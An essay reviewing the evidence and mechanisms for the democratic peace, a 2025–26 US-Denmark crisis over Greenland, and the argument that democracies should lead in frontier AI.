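# Democratic peace theory and whether regime type matters for peace in the age of AI

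## What the democratic peace is and how strong the evidence is

Democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace, and the body of research on it is called democratic peace theory. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that republican government would make states slower to fight. In the 1960s, scholars began testing it against lists of wars. Most specialists now accept the pattern but still disagree about its cause. Proposed causes include elections, shared norms, trade, wealth and Cold War alliances.

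The theory is now used in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that peace is more secure if democracies lead in the technology. Others expect AI to change democracies and autocracies from within, in ways that could make war more or less likely. The finding is of limited use to both arguments because it covers only pairs of democracies. The most discussed AI rivalry is between the United States, a democracy, and China, an autocracy, and the democratic peace gives no reason to expect such a mixed pair to stay at peace.

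### What the datasets count

Most statistical studies examine dyads, which are pairs of states observed year by year. France and Germany in 1925 count as one observation, and the same pair in 1926 counts as another. For each observation, researchers record each state's regime type (how it chooses and constrains its rulers) and whether the two states clashed.

The usual source for regime type is Polity, a dataset that scores states every year on two eleven-point scales, one for democratic features and one for autocratic features. Subtracting the autocracy score from the democracy score gives a number from −10 to +10. Chiba and Gartzke (2021), in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, follow convention and count a state as a democracy if it scores 6 or above. The scores are judgements, and some look odd today. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Permanent Friends?*, point out that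 Polity gives the United States of the late 1840s a perfect 10, when slavery was legal and women could not vote.

The Correlates of War project, which maintains the standard lists of wars, requires at least 1,000 battle deaths for a conflict to count as a war. The broader category of militarized disputes covers any threat, display or use of force between states, including war. Because wars between democracies are so rare, most regressions use disputes instead, and many published results about the "democratic peace" are therefore mainly about threats and border incidents.

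Few wars are possible exceptions to the democratic peace, and definitions can determine which of them count. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford University literature review, lists the War of 1812 and the Spanish-American War of 1898 as apparent exceptions. Whether they count depends on whether Britain in 1812 and Spain in 1898 were democracies.

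Scholars use "democratic peace" for three claims: that democracies are more peaceful in general (monadic), that they are peaceful towards each other (dyadic), and that a world with more democracies has less war (systemic). Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali tested all three in 1989 on data from 1816 to 1976. According to Democracy Action Lab's summary of the results, democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes, but they were less likely to escalate them to war. Pairs of democracies rarely went to war and had fewer disputes, though democracies initiated conflicts with non-democracies. Periods with a larger share of democratic pairs saw more conflicts overall but fewer wars.

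Later work has mostly supported that picture. The political scientist Stuart Bremer reported a monadic peace in 1992, but *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* reran the analysis and found that the result depended on how democracy was measured. The systemic claim has stronger support. In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) found that high levels of democracy in the world lowered the risk of disputes for all pairs of states, including autocratic ones. Gartzke and Weisiger instead attribute the long decline in conflict to economic development. Only the dyadic claim has close to a consensus.

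### From Babst to Russett

Dean Babst published the first quantitative test in 1964, in *The Wisconsin Sociologist*. Babst searched the political scientist Quincy Wright's list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between independent states with elected governments. Many elected governments took part in the two world wars, but Babst found that they were always on the same side.

A count of zero wars between democracies is hard to interpret without knowing how many chance alone would have produced. Melvin Small and David Singer of the Correlates of War project raised this problem in 1976. By their count, democracies fought about as often and as bloodily as other states. They suspected that geography explained why democracies rarely fought each other, since most wars are between neighbours and few democracies shared a border for much of the period.

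Michael Doyle revived the idea in 1983 with an essay on Kant. He argued that liberal states had kept peace among themselves for well over a century while fighting many wars against other states. His thesis therefore included the fact that democracies are often at war, which had seemed to count against the idea. Ray (1998), in *Does Democracy Cause Peace?*, credits new datasets and methods since the mid-1970s with building the empirical case. Bruce Russett's *Grasping the Democratic Peace* (1993) confirmed the absence of wars between democracies since 1815 and proposed norms and institutions as reasons. Ray, in *The Democratic Path to Peace*, treats 1993 as the year the research programme became fully established.

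### Kant's three articles as a regression

Kant's essay contains three "definitive articles" of peace: every state should have a republican constitution, the law of nations should rest on a federation of free states, and a cosmopolitan law of hospitality should let foreigners arrive and seek dealings without meeting hostility. Kant also wrote that the spirit of commerce cannot coexist with war.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett measured Kant's republican constitutions with Polity scores, his cosmopolitan law with trade between the two states, and his federation with the number of intergovernmental organizations to which both belong. These measures fit Kant's ideas loosely, because he distinguished a republic from a democracy and the count includes technical bodies of every sort. Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, name the Central Commission for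 the Navigation of the Rhine as the oldest intergovernmental organization still in existence, and report that the average pair of states shared 33 memberships between 1950 and 1985.

In simplified form the model is:

log-odds of a dispute this year = a + b₁ × (lower democracy score) + b₂ × (trade dependence) + b₃ × (shared organizations) + controls

The controls include alliances, the balance of power, distance, a shared border and whether either state is a major power. Using the lower of the two democracy scores assumes that the less constrained government determines the risk of conflict. The variable therefore doesn't change when the democracy in a mixed pair becomes more democratic.

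In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) report results for 1885 to 1992 from a project covering nearly 10,000 pairs of states. Compared with a typical pair, the yearly probability of a dispute is 33 percent lower if the less democratic state's democracy score is one standard deviation higher. It is 43 percent lower if both states depend economically on their trade with each other, and 24 percent lower if they share a dense network of organizations. Raising all three together cuts the probability by 71 percent, which matches the separate effects multiplied together (0.67 × 0.57 × 0.76 ≈ 0.29). These reductions are from an already low probability, since most pairs have no dispute in most years.

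The democracy result also held up best when others tried to reproduce it. Oneal and Russett describe an independent assessment by Scott Bennett and Allan Stam in which the democratic peace survived all twelve tests of one type, while the effect of trade survived nine and that of shared organizations survived none. The largest technical challenge came from Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon, who compared each pair of countries only with itself over time and found no significant effect of joint democracy or trade. Oneal and Russett rejected both conclusions in their reply, *Clear and Clean* (2003). Green and colleagues' method has a drawback because it discards every pair that never had a dispute, and those pairs make up most of the data and are disproportionately democratic.

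### Is the link spurious?

Critics have mostly accepted the correlation but denied that democracy causes it. One objection is that there have often been too few democracies to draw firm conclusions. If only two states in the world are democracies, they form one pair, and a century of peace between them is weak evidence. On Gartzke and Weisiger's count, democracies have made up between 3 and 46 percent of states since 1816. Fewer than one pair of states in a thousand is jointly democratic at the bottom of that range, compared with about one in five at the top. The nineteenth century therefore provides little evidence, and most of the statistical evidence comes from after 1945.

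That is also when most democracies were on one side of the Cold War. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in the 1990s that a common enemy, and the alliances it produced, explained the peace among them. The common enemy would then be a confounder, a third factor behind both democracy and peace. Oneal and Russett responded in *The Kantian Peace* by extending the data back to 1885 and forward to 1992. They found that the benefits of democracy and trade appeared well before the Cold War and after it. This weakens the Cold War explanation, though data ending in 1992 cover very little of the period after the Cold War.

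In a 1994 article, Christopher Layne examined four crises in which democracies came close to war, among them the Trent affair, which began in 1861 when the Union navy seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship, and the Anglo-American dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. As Democracy Action Lab recounts, Layne found little sign in government records or public debate of a norm against fighting a fellow democracy. Leaders made threats, prepared for war, and backed down according to interests and relative power. These findings weaken explanations of the democratic peace that rely on mutual respect more than they weaken the correlation between shared democracy and peace, because four crises chosen for their danger cannot show how often democracies fight.

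The most developed rival explanation is the capitalist peace, which holds that democracies are peaceful because they are rich and financially open. Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development, open financial markets and shared interests explain why rich states seldom fight. States gain little from conquest where wealth lies in mobile and intangible assets, and financial ties give governments ways to settle disputes without force.

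Trade and wealth could either cause both democracy and peace or be a means by which democracy causes peace, as Chiba and Gartzke explain. In the first case, a researcher has to control for them, and if the democracy effect then disappears, it was spurious. In the second, the same control removes part of democracy's own effect, and its disappearance would show only how democracy leads to peace. The regression output is identical in both cases. In much of this literature, researchers use the same data but disagree about the direction of causation.

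In 2013, Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett answered a later version of the economic argument, in which Mousseau traced the peace to economies that rely on contracts, as measured by spending on life insurance. According to *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, a summary of their article, more than 90 percent of the values for that central variable were imputed, meaning estimated to fill gaps, and the outcome variable contained coding errors. Dafoe and colleagues ran 144 alternative models that controlled for life insurance and found robust support for the democratic peace. This rules out one poor proxy for capitalism but doesn't settle the direction of causation.

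### What "47 times more prevalent" means

Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, tried to move beyond the usual debate over which control variables to include. They calculated how strong an unknown confounder would need to be to explain away the whole association between democracy and peace. It would have to be 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs of states.

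The logic comes from the smoking debate of the 1950s. Sceptics suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Jerome Cornfield replied that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and smoking doesn't cause it, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

For war the steps are as follows. Ordinary pairs of states have gone to war about 47 times as often, per year of observation, as democratic pairs. Assume joint democracy has no effect. Some other condition must then account for the gap, so imagine a hazard that makes war likelier. Let q₁ be the share of ordinary pairs with the hazard and q₂ the share of democratic pairs with it. Let r be the yearly risk of war with the hazard and s the smaller risk without it. The ratio of the two war rates is:

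[q₁r + (1 − q₁)s] / [q₂r + (1 − q₂)s]

This ratio is largest when s is zero, meaning that only pairs with the hazard go to war. It then equals q₁/q₂, so for the ratio to reach 47, the hazard must be at least 47 times as common among ordinary pairs as among democratic pairs. If half of ordinary pairs have the hazard, no more than about one democratic pair in 94 can have it. The hazard must also multiply the risk of war by at least 47.

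The published wording instead describes the confounder as something that democratic pairs have. If the trait promotes peace, as a shared alliance might, the required ratio compares the shares of pairs that lack it, so the requirement is less strict than it sounds. A trait found in 99 percent of democratic pairs and 53 percent of the rest would reach that ratio, because 1 percent and 47 percent would lack it, provided no pair with the trait ever went to war. That is still a very demanding condition. Imai and Lo conclude that the confounders already proposed are far too weak to meet it, and that the association is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

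The figure of forty-seven in the smoking comparison applies only to wars. For militarized disputes of all kinds, the ratio is between two and three, well below the smoking benchmark, and a fairly ordinary confounder could produce it. The war figure depends on a handful of events at most. Under some codings of democracy, there are no wars between democracies and the ratio becomes infinite, but this reflects how few cases there are and is no reason for more confidence. The test also depends on regimes and wars being coded correctly, and a high ratio does not show which feature of democracy keeps the peace or whether peace came before democracy.

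States under threat tend to concentrate power in the executive, so democracy may be more likely to develop in safe neighbourhoods. Chiba and Gartzke tried to isolate the effect of democracy with an instrument, a variable that affects conflict only through regime type. They used the national fertility rate, arguing that smaller families free women for education and politics and so favour democratization. An ordinary regression on their data, which cover neighbouring states from 1960 to 2010, reproduced the democratic peace. When they used the instrument, the result reversed, and democracies appeared more likely than other states to initiate disputes against democracies.

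This would seriously weaken the case for the democratic peace if the instrument were sound. But fertility moves with wealth, urbanization and the status of women, any of which might affect conflict directly. Chiba and Gartzke control for several of these and run checks, but they acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption behind the instrument. One result from a debatable instrument is not enough to overturn the pattern for wars, though it is a fair warning about how much the evidence on disputes depends on the choice of model.

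### Treating pairs as if they were alone

Regressions on dyads treat pairs of states as independent observations, but a single decision can create many hostile pairs, as when a coalition attacks one state. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* modelled the connections between pairs and found that the Kantian variables lost most of their statistical power, although higher joint democracy still went with fewer disputes. *Triangulating War* (2018) found no support for a democratic peace or for a peace among autocracies once its models accounted for common enemies. This is a new form of Farber and Gowa's argument, and the usual reply is that democracies may share enemies because they are democracies.

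PsyPost's *Sorry, Kant* (2015), a reprinted Ohio State University press release, caused some confusion by telling readers that there may be no such thing as a democratic peace. It was based on *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014), by Skyler Cranmer, Elizabeth Menninga and Peter Mucha. They measured how far the world splits into separate cliques of states linked by trade, organizations and democracy, and used this to forecast the level of violent conflict worldwide. Their forecasts beat the standard model's, especially five and ten years ahead. The result is interesting, but a model of worldwide conflict is an indirect way to find out whether two democracies fight each other.

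### Whether the effect fades as democracies multiply

Gartzke and Weisiger argue that democracies keep peace with each other because they are similar, and that this similarity matters less as democracy becomes more common. A few democracies surrounded by autocracies have a reason to stick together. When half the world is democratic, being a democracy no longer identifies a country as a friend, and other disputes matter more.

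They began with a simulation that produced a pattern much like the democratic peace, even though its democracies and autocracies were identical apart from the label. Each state preferred others like itself, and the label mattered less as it became more common. When democracies made up 3 to 46 percent of states, conflict occurred in 0.57 percent of interactions between democracies, 0.83 percent of those between autocracies and 3.7 percent of those in mixed pairs.

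They then analyzed 634,684 yearly observations of real pairs from 1816 to 2000. As democracies spread, the predicted yearly chance of a dispute between two full democracies almost tripled, to roughly 0.06 percent, while the chance between a full democracy and a full autocracy fell to about 0.07 percent. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett dispute the first trend. *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors* reports that they corrected errors in the data and tests in a 2013 version of the argument and found that democratic pairs became more peaceful as democracies multiplied. The direction of the trend therefore depends on the specification, and even in the pessimistic estimate the chance of a dispute rises only from very low to low.

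The same regressions contain a less contested result, that mixed pairs of a democracy and an autocracy are the most prone to conflict. In the model without any trend, Gartzke and Weisiger's coefficients imply that the odds of a dispute are about twice as high for a full democracy and a full autocracy as for two full democracies, and about three times as high as for two full autocracies. Most studies agree about mixed pairs, and other researchers have also found peace among autocracies, though it is usually weaker than peace among democracies.

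## Why democracies might not fight each other

An explanation of the democratic peace also has to account for the high rate of conflict between democracies and autocracies. If democracies were simply averse to war, that would explain only the peace between them. Most explanations start from one of four ideas: that citizens refuse wars whose burdens they would bear, that democracies share norms, that elected leaders can make believable threats, or that leaders who depend on many supporters cannot risk losing a war.

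### Citizens who pay for the war

Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* that if a state needs its citizens' consent to go to war, they will hesitate to give it, because they would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt. He contrasted them with a monarch who owns the state, who gives up no banquets or hunting parties and can start a war for trivial reasons. The argument assumes that ordinary people bear most of the burden of war, that they foresee this, and that the government cannot act without them.

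None of these assumptions concerns the enemy's regime. If they hold, a democracy should be reluctant to fight anyone, so a democracy and an autocracy should go to war only when the autocracy forces it. Two autocracies should be the most warlike pair, since neither has citizens holding it back. The historical record contradicts both predictions.

Sebastian Rosato's *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003) gives reasons why voters can fail to prevent wars. The losses in most wars fall on a small professional army and its families, so the typical voter loses little. Nationalism can make the public keener on war than its leaders are, and leaders can shape opinion or send troops before a legislature votes. Kant's argument that citizens will oppose wars they must fight and fund is more plausible for a large war that needs conscription and heavy taxes than for a distant campaign by volunteers.

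### Shared norms and perceived liberalism

Bruce Russett and Zeev Maoz proposed that habits of compromise keep democracies from fighting each other. Politicians in a democracy settle disputes by bargaining and voting, and they accept losing because they expect to keep their rights and compete again. They carry these habits into foreign policy and expect other democracies to do the same. A democratic government doesn't expect an autocracy to compromise and fears that the autocracy will exploit its concessions, so it becomes as ready to use force as its opponent. This explains why a democracy can be peaceful towards one neighbour and aggressive towards another.

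John Owen's *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace* (1994) adds that the peace depends on whether liberals see the other state as liberal. Liberals believe that people everywhere want freedom and that free peoples have no good reason to fight each other, and they distrust governments that deny freedom. Elections and a free press let them influence even leaders who don't share this view. Owen explains the War of 1812, one of the apparent exceptions to the democratic peace, by the fact that most Americans then regarded Britain as a monarchy rather than a fellow free state. His account also predicts that democracies will be actively suspicious of non-democracies, which fits the high rate of conflict between them better than Kant's argument does.

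Perceptions of which countries are democratic may result from foreign policy as well as shape it. Ido Oren showed in 1995 that American scholars, including Woodrow Wilson, had admired imperial Germany as an advanced constitutional state before the First World War, but came to see it as an autocracy as relations worsened. If governments and publics stop calling a country democratic once they quarrel with it, their view of its regime cannot explain why they quarrelled.

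Rosato objected that democracies often break these norms. Britain and France fought colonial wars of conquest that were neither defensive nor liberating. During the Cold War, the United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and worked against Salvador Allende's government in Chile before the 1973 coup. Defenders reply that the targeted democracies were young or fragile, and that Washington acted covertly because it expected the public to object. The second reply is partly persuasive, but a norm that governments can evade by acting in secret is fairly weak protection.

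Branislav Slantchev, Anna Alexandrova and Erik Gartzke replied differently in 2005, arguing that norms might make war less likely without preventing every hostile act, so counterexamples alone cannot refute the normative explanation. Successful restraint also leaves few traces, because many potential crises between democracies never begin. This is a fair criticism of Rosato's method, but defenders of the explanation still need evidence that norms cause the restraint.

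For *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States about a country that was close to building a nuclear bomb. They randomly varied whether the country was described as a democracy, and they also varied its alliances and trade. Respondents then said whether they would support a military strike on the country's nuclear sites.

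In Britain, about 34 percent of respondents supported striking an autocracy and 21 percent supported striking a democracy. In the United States, the figures were about 53 and 42 percent. Answers to follow-up questions suggested that this was because people saw a nuclear-armed democracy as less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack one. They did not expect a strike on a democracy to do much more harm to their own country or to fail more often. This favours norms and perceptions over any explanation in which voters calculate the losses from fighting.

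Such experiments can still mislead. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey showed in 2018 that people told that a country is a democracy also make guesses about its wealth, religion and location. Some of the effect may therefore come from respondents imagining a country more like their own. And the gap of 11 to 13 points matters only if leaders respond to it. Four in ten Americans in the survey were willing to bomb a democracy, enough to give a president who wanted to do so a large base of support.

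### Audience costs

In a 1994 article on domestic audiences and international disputes, James Fearon treated war as a problem of information. Two governments in a crisis would often prefer a settlement, but each has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so neither believes the other. A public threat can solve this if the leader would be punished at home for making it and then backing down. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost.

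Suppose that war over an island would leave a leader worse off by 3, and that quietly giving up the claim would leave the leader no worse off. If retreating after a public threat would leave the leader worse off by 1, the leader can bluff, because retreat is still better than war when the opponent resists. If retreating would leave the leader worse off by 5, a failed bluff would push the leader into an unwanted war. That leader has good reason not to bluff, and opponents have good reason to take the threats seriously.

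Fearon suggested that democratic leaders usually face higher audience costs for backing down because voters can remove them. Two democracies can then learn each other's intentions before fighting starts. In a mixed pair, the autocracy's threats remain hard to read. The argument implies that mixed pairs should be more dangerous than democratic pairs but safer than autocratic ones, where neither side can signal well. In the data, mixed pairs are more dangerous than democratic pairs but no safer than autocratic ones.

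Some scholars also doubt that democracies' threats work better at all. Earlier studies found that states resisted less often when a democracy started a militarized dispute. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected that many of those disputes contained no threat intended to change the other side's behaviour, such as when a patrol seized a fishing boat. They examined 210 explicit demands backed by threats of force between 1918 and 2001, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

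The result is hard to reconcile with a large democratic advantage, though it doesn't rule out audience costs. A target that already expects a democracy to carry out its threats may concede before any explicit threat, so the recorded cases would overrepresent targets with reasons to resist. Some autocrats may also face audience costs. Weeks argued in 2008 that party or military elites who can remove a leader may punish an empty threat much as voters do. On that view, a one-party state could signal about as well as a democracy, but a personal dictator could not.

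### Leaders who need many supporters

*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) does not rely on norms and assumes only that leaders want to stay in office. Its argument belongs to selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. An elected president needs millions of voters, while a dictator may need only a few generals and businessmen.

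Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and offices, or with public goods, such as security and victory in war. Private goods have to be divided, so each supporter's share shrinks as the coalition grows, but everyone enjoys a victory in full however large the coalition is.

A simple example shows why this affects war. A leader has 20 units to spend either on private rewards or on the war effort. Spending them on the war raises the chance of victory by 0.3, and victory is worth 1 to each supporter. If W is the number of supporters, each gains 0.3 × 1 from the better odds and loses 20/W in private rewards. Extra effort therefore pleases the coalition only if:

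0.3 > 20/W, or W > 66.7

A leader with 10 supporters holds back because trying harder would take 2 units from each of them for a gain worth 0.3. With the same values but 1,000 supporters, the leader tries harder, because each supporter gives up only 0.02 for the same gain. The leader's choice changes at 67 supporters.

This makes democracies unattractive targets. Suppose an attacker values victory at 1 and loses 0.4 by fighting. It has a 60 percent chance of beating a small-coalition state, which holds back. Attacking that state is worthwhile, since the expected gain of 0.6 is more than 0.4. A large-coalition state would try harder and cut the attacker's chance to 30 percent, so the expected gain would be only 0.3 and attacking would not be worthwhile.

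Democratic leaders also have more to fear from defeat. After a lost war, the dictator's ten supporters still have their 2 units each, which is more than victory would have been worth to them, so they have little reason to desert. The democratic leader's thousand supporters have neither victory nor private rewards. Suppose defeat always costs this leader office, victory always saves it, and staying at peace gives an 80 percent chance of keeping it. The leader should then start a war only if the chance of winning is above 80 percent, while the dictator can accept much worse odds.

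Two democracies can't both have an 80 percent chance of winning a war against each other. The one with poor odds will prefer to negotiate, and the other will prefer a good settlement to a war against an opponent that would fight hard. When a democracy faces an autocracy, the autocracy may accept a risky war that a democracy would avoid, and the democracy may attack if it expects to win.

The logic is therefore consistent with wars against weak states, including colonial conquests. It is even consistent with a strong democracy attacking a weak one, although the theory predicts that the weak one will give way first. The theory can thus accommodate some of Rosato's counterexamples, but it gives an unflattering account of why democracies keep the peace. It also implies that peace depends on how many supporters a leader needs, and AI might reduce that number.

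In later tests on data from 1816 to 1993, the theory's creators found that, as it predicted, leaders with large coalitions were reluctant to fight unless the odds were overwhelmingly in their favor. The odds made no such difference to leaders with small coalitions. Rosato questioned whether democratic leaders have more to lose from defeat. Autocrats lose office less often after a defeat, but those who do are more likely to face exile, prison or death, and a small risk of execution may deter a leader as much as a large risk of losing an election.

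Philip Arena and Nicholas Nicoletti raised a more basic objection in 2014, arguing that the selectorate explanation of the democratic peace fails under ultimatum bargaining, where one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other accepts or fights. The 1999 model treats the value of a negotiated settlement as given, but in an ultimatum game the state making the offer adjusts it to how well the other would do in a war.

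Suppose a challenger and its target are bargaining over how to divide something worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. If the target holds back effort in a war, it has a 0.3 chance of winning, so war is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, and it will accept an offer of 0.2. If it tries harder, its chance rises to 0.6 and it will accept nothing below 0.5. The challenger keeps 0.8 in the first case, compared with 0.6 from fighting, and 0.5 in the second, compared with 0.3. A deal leaves the challenger 0.2 better off than war in both cases, so trying harder gets the target better terms but doesn't make war less likely.

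In such a model, war happens when a challenger misjudges what the target will accept, or when the two cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Neither problem disappears because both leaders have large coalitions. Democracies may still fight harder and pick their wars more carefully, but those habits alone would no longer explain why they don't fight each other.

### The Greenland crisis of 2025–26

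The United States and Denmark are founding members of NATO, and scholars have long counted both as democracies. Yet in January 2026 Danish soldiers prepared to fight American troops over Greenland, a self-governing territory of the Danish kingdom.

Donald Trump suggested buying Greenland in 2019 and returned to the idea after winning the 2024 election. He refused to rule out military or economic measures to get it (Percival 2026, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*). In early 2026 he threatened to impose tariffs on European allies until Greenland came under American control, and suggested that the United States might leave NATO (Sutherland 2026, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*).

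An American attack on Venezuela on 3 January 2026 led Denmark to speed up its military preparations. *Denmark, Europe planned for U.S. military confrontation over Greenland* (Thorsson, 2026) summarizes reporting on these preparations by the Danish broadcaster DR. Danish troops went to Greenland with contingents from France, Germany, Norway and Sweden, officially for an exercise named Arctic Endurance. They had live ammunition, orders to fight if attacked, blood supplies for the wounded, and explosives to destroy the runways at Nuuk and Kangerlussuaq. The aim was to ensure that the United States could not take the island without an openly hostile act.

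Accounts differ on how close an attack was. Sten Rynning, a war scholar at the University of Southern Denmark, reports that the Danish government believed, based on confidential intelligence, that some sort of American military mission was imminent. In *Professor Sten Rynning Answers a Range of Questions About Greenland* (2026), he also argues that the deployment ruled out a quick and bloodless operation like the one in Venezuela. DR's intelligence sources said they had no concrete evidence of a planned attack, and that uncertainty about American decisions drove the planning.

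On 14 January the Danish and Greenlandic foreign ministers met Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Washington. The meeting did not settle the dispute, but Rynning credits it with opening a diplomatic track. A week later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force. After meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, Trump announced the framework of a future deal.

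The three governments signed an agreement on 22 September. The treaty text (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*) reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognizes Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It lets the United States expand its Pituffik base and open new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. Percival adds that the deal has no expiry date and gives the United States a say over sensitive foreign investment. Rynning pointed out in May, during the talks, that a 1951 treaty already allowed the United States to expand its military presence after consultation.

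Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November, and Denmark's approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none. According to Inquisitr's *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0* (2026), it takes effect once Denmark and Greenland formally notify Washington of both approvals. *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US* (Bryant, 2026) reports that the Danish foreign minister said that the deal removed all uncertainty over the territory but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding.

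The crisis is a problem for the norms explanation, whose central claim is that democracies expect restraint from each other. Denmark and several of its democratic allies stopped expecting it from the United States. Owen's version may still hold, because it allows for leaders who don't share liberal beliefs and relies on the public and institutions to restrain them. Senator Lisa Murkowski and others did try to restrain Trump, introducing a bill on 13 January to bar federal spending on the occupation or annexation of a NATO member's territory (Rice 2026). He retreated eight days later, but the timing alone doesn't show that Congress or voters caused it. For the same reason, the retreat is weak evidence for Kant's view that citizens hold their governments back from war.

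Audience costs did not keep Trump from backing down. He ruled out force and later signed a deal that left Greenland Danish. His threats were perhaps too vague to create a large penalty for retreat, and he could present the result as a success, claiming that it gave the United States "permanent control" over Greenland's security. Denmark made its position credible mostly by deploying troops, which an autocracy could also have done.

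Selectorate theory explains this case a little better. Denmark and its allies made Greenland harder to take, and Denmark, the weaker democracy, made concessions. But the United States would almost certainly have won a fight for the island, so fear of military defeat is a poor explanation for its restraint. An attack would probably have done political damage by killing soldiers from allied countries, breaking NATO and starting a trade conflict with Europe. That damage depended more on alliances and trade than on the size of either country's winning coalition. The settlement looks like ordinary bargaining, in which the United States got bases and Denmark kept sovereignty.

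The dispute over Greenland did not become a war, so it is not an exception to the finding about wars between democracies. At most, it counts as a militarized dispute between two democracies. Christopher Layne stressed interests and relative power in explaining earlier crises between democracies, and his explanation fits Greenland better than any of the four mechanisms.

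## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

The argument for democratic leadership in AI, like Layne's explanation of crises between democracies, is mostly about power. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for AI chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the plan as a way to end Chinese aggression and then use AI to defeat censorship and help Chinese citizens win democratic reforms.

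Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He argued that democracies should use such AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). At the time, he thought slowing AI down was essentially impossible because autocracies would keep developing it (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*).

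Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, makes the fullest case. It contrasts a future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones with one in which the two countries are nearly level. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted to slow AI development but still keep the American lead. The slowdown would come first through independent evaluators inside companies, then through coordination among democracies, and finally through coordination with authoritarian governments.

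The argument also has supporters outside Anthropic. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer recounts in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In his September essay, Amodei cited the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as agreeing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

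The argument depends on four claims:

- Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, will shift military power.
- That power is a greater threat to peace in autocratic hands.
- Democracies can win and keep a lead by restricting compute, the chips and computing power used to train and run AI.
- Seeking the lead will not itself bring about a war or unsafe AI.

### From better models to military power

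In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. Ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones and ten million on weapons research. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

Anthropic gives a more immediate example in its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. It adds that the Chinese military already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

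Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that to get drones, a country needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained units as well as a model that tops a benchmark. The United States could have the better model while China has the better robots, and a lead matters only if it lets one side do something that the other can't counter. In *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk interview, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues from history that great powers rise by using general-purpose technologies throughout their economies. American car factories, for instance, helped to produce tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. Anthropic partly agrees, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

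The claim is most convincing for cyberattacks, because the software is the weapon and a country with a lead of a few months could do real damage. Superiority in drones or missiles takes years to build up, and China is strong in production.

### A stronger democracy facing an autocracy

Neither *2028* nor *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions the democratic peace. Anthropic and Amodei instead want democracies to lead to deter attacks, prevent Chinese military dominance and limit AI-enabled repression. These aims mostly concern who would prevail in a confrontation and on what terms. A country could achieve them without making war less likely, and a world dominated by one autocracy might have few wars.

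The democratic peace wouldn't help their case much anyway. The United States and China are a mixed pair, and the finding gives no reason to think such a pair is safer when the democracy is the stronger side. Selectorate theory suggests it could be more dangerous, because it predicts that democratic leaders will fight when they are confident of winning. If a decisive lead in AI raised an American president's chance of victory from 60 to 95 percent, it would remove the theory's main restraint on going to war. China might make concessions to avoid a war, but the peace would then result from American strength.

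Only weak evidence supports the monadic claim that democracies are more peaceful in general, so it gives advocates little support. Current Affairs criticized Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when the United States had just invaded another country. The better argument for trusting democracies with this power is that voters, courts and legislatures can restrain its use, as long as the leading democracy stays democratic.

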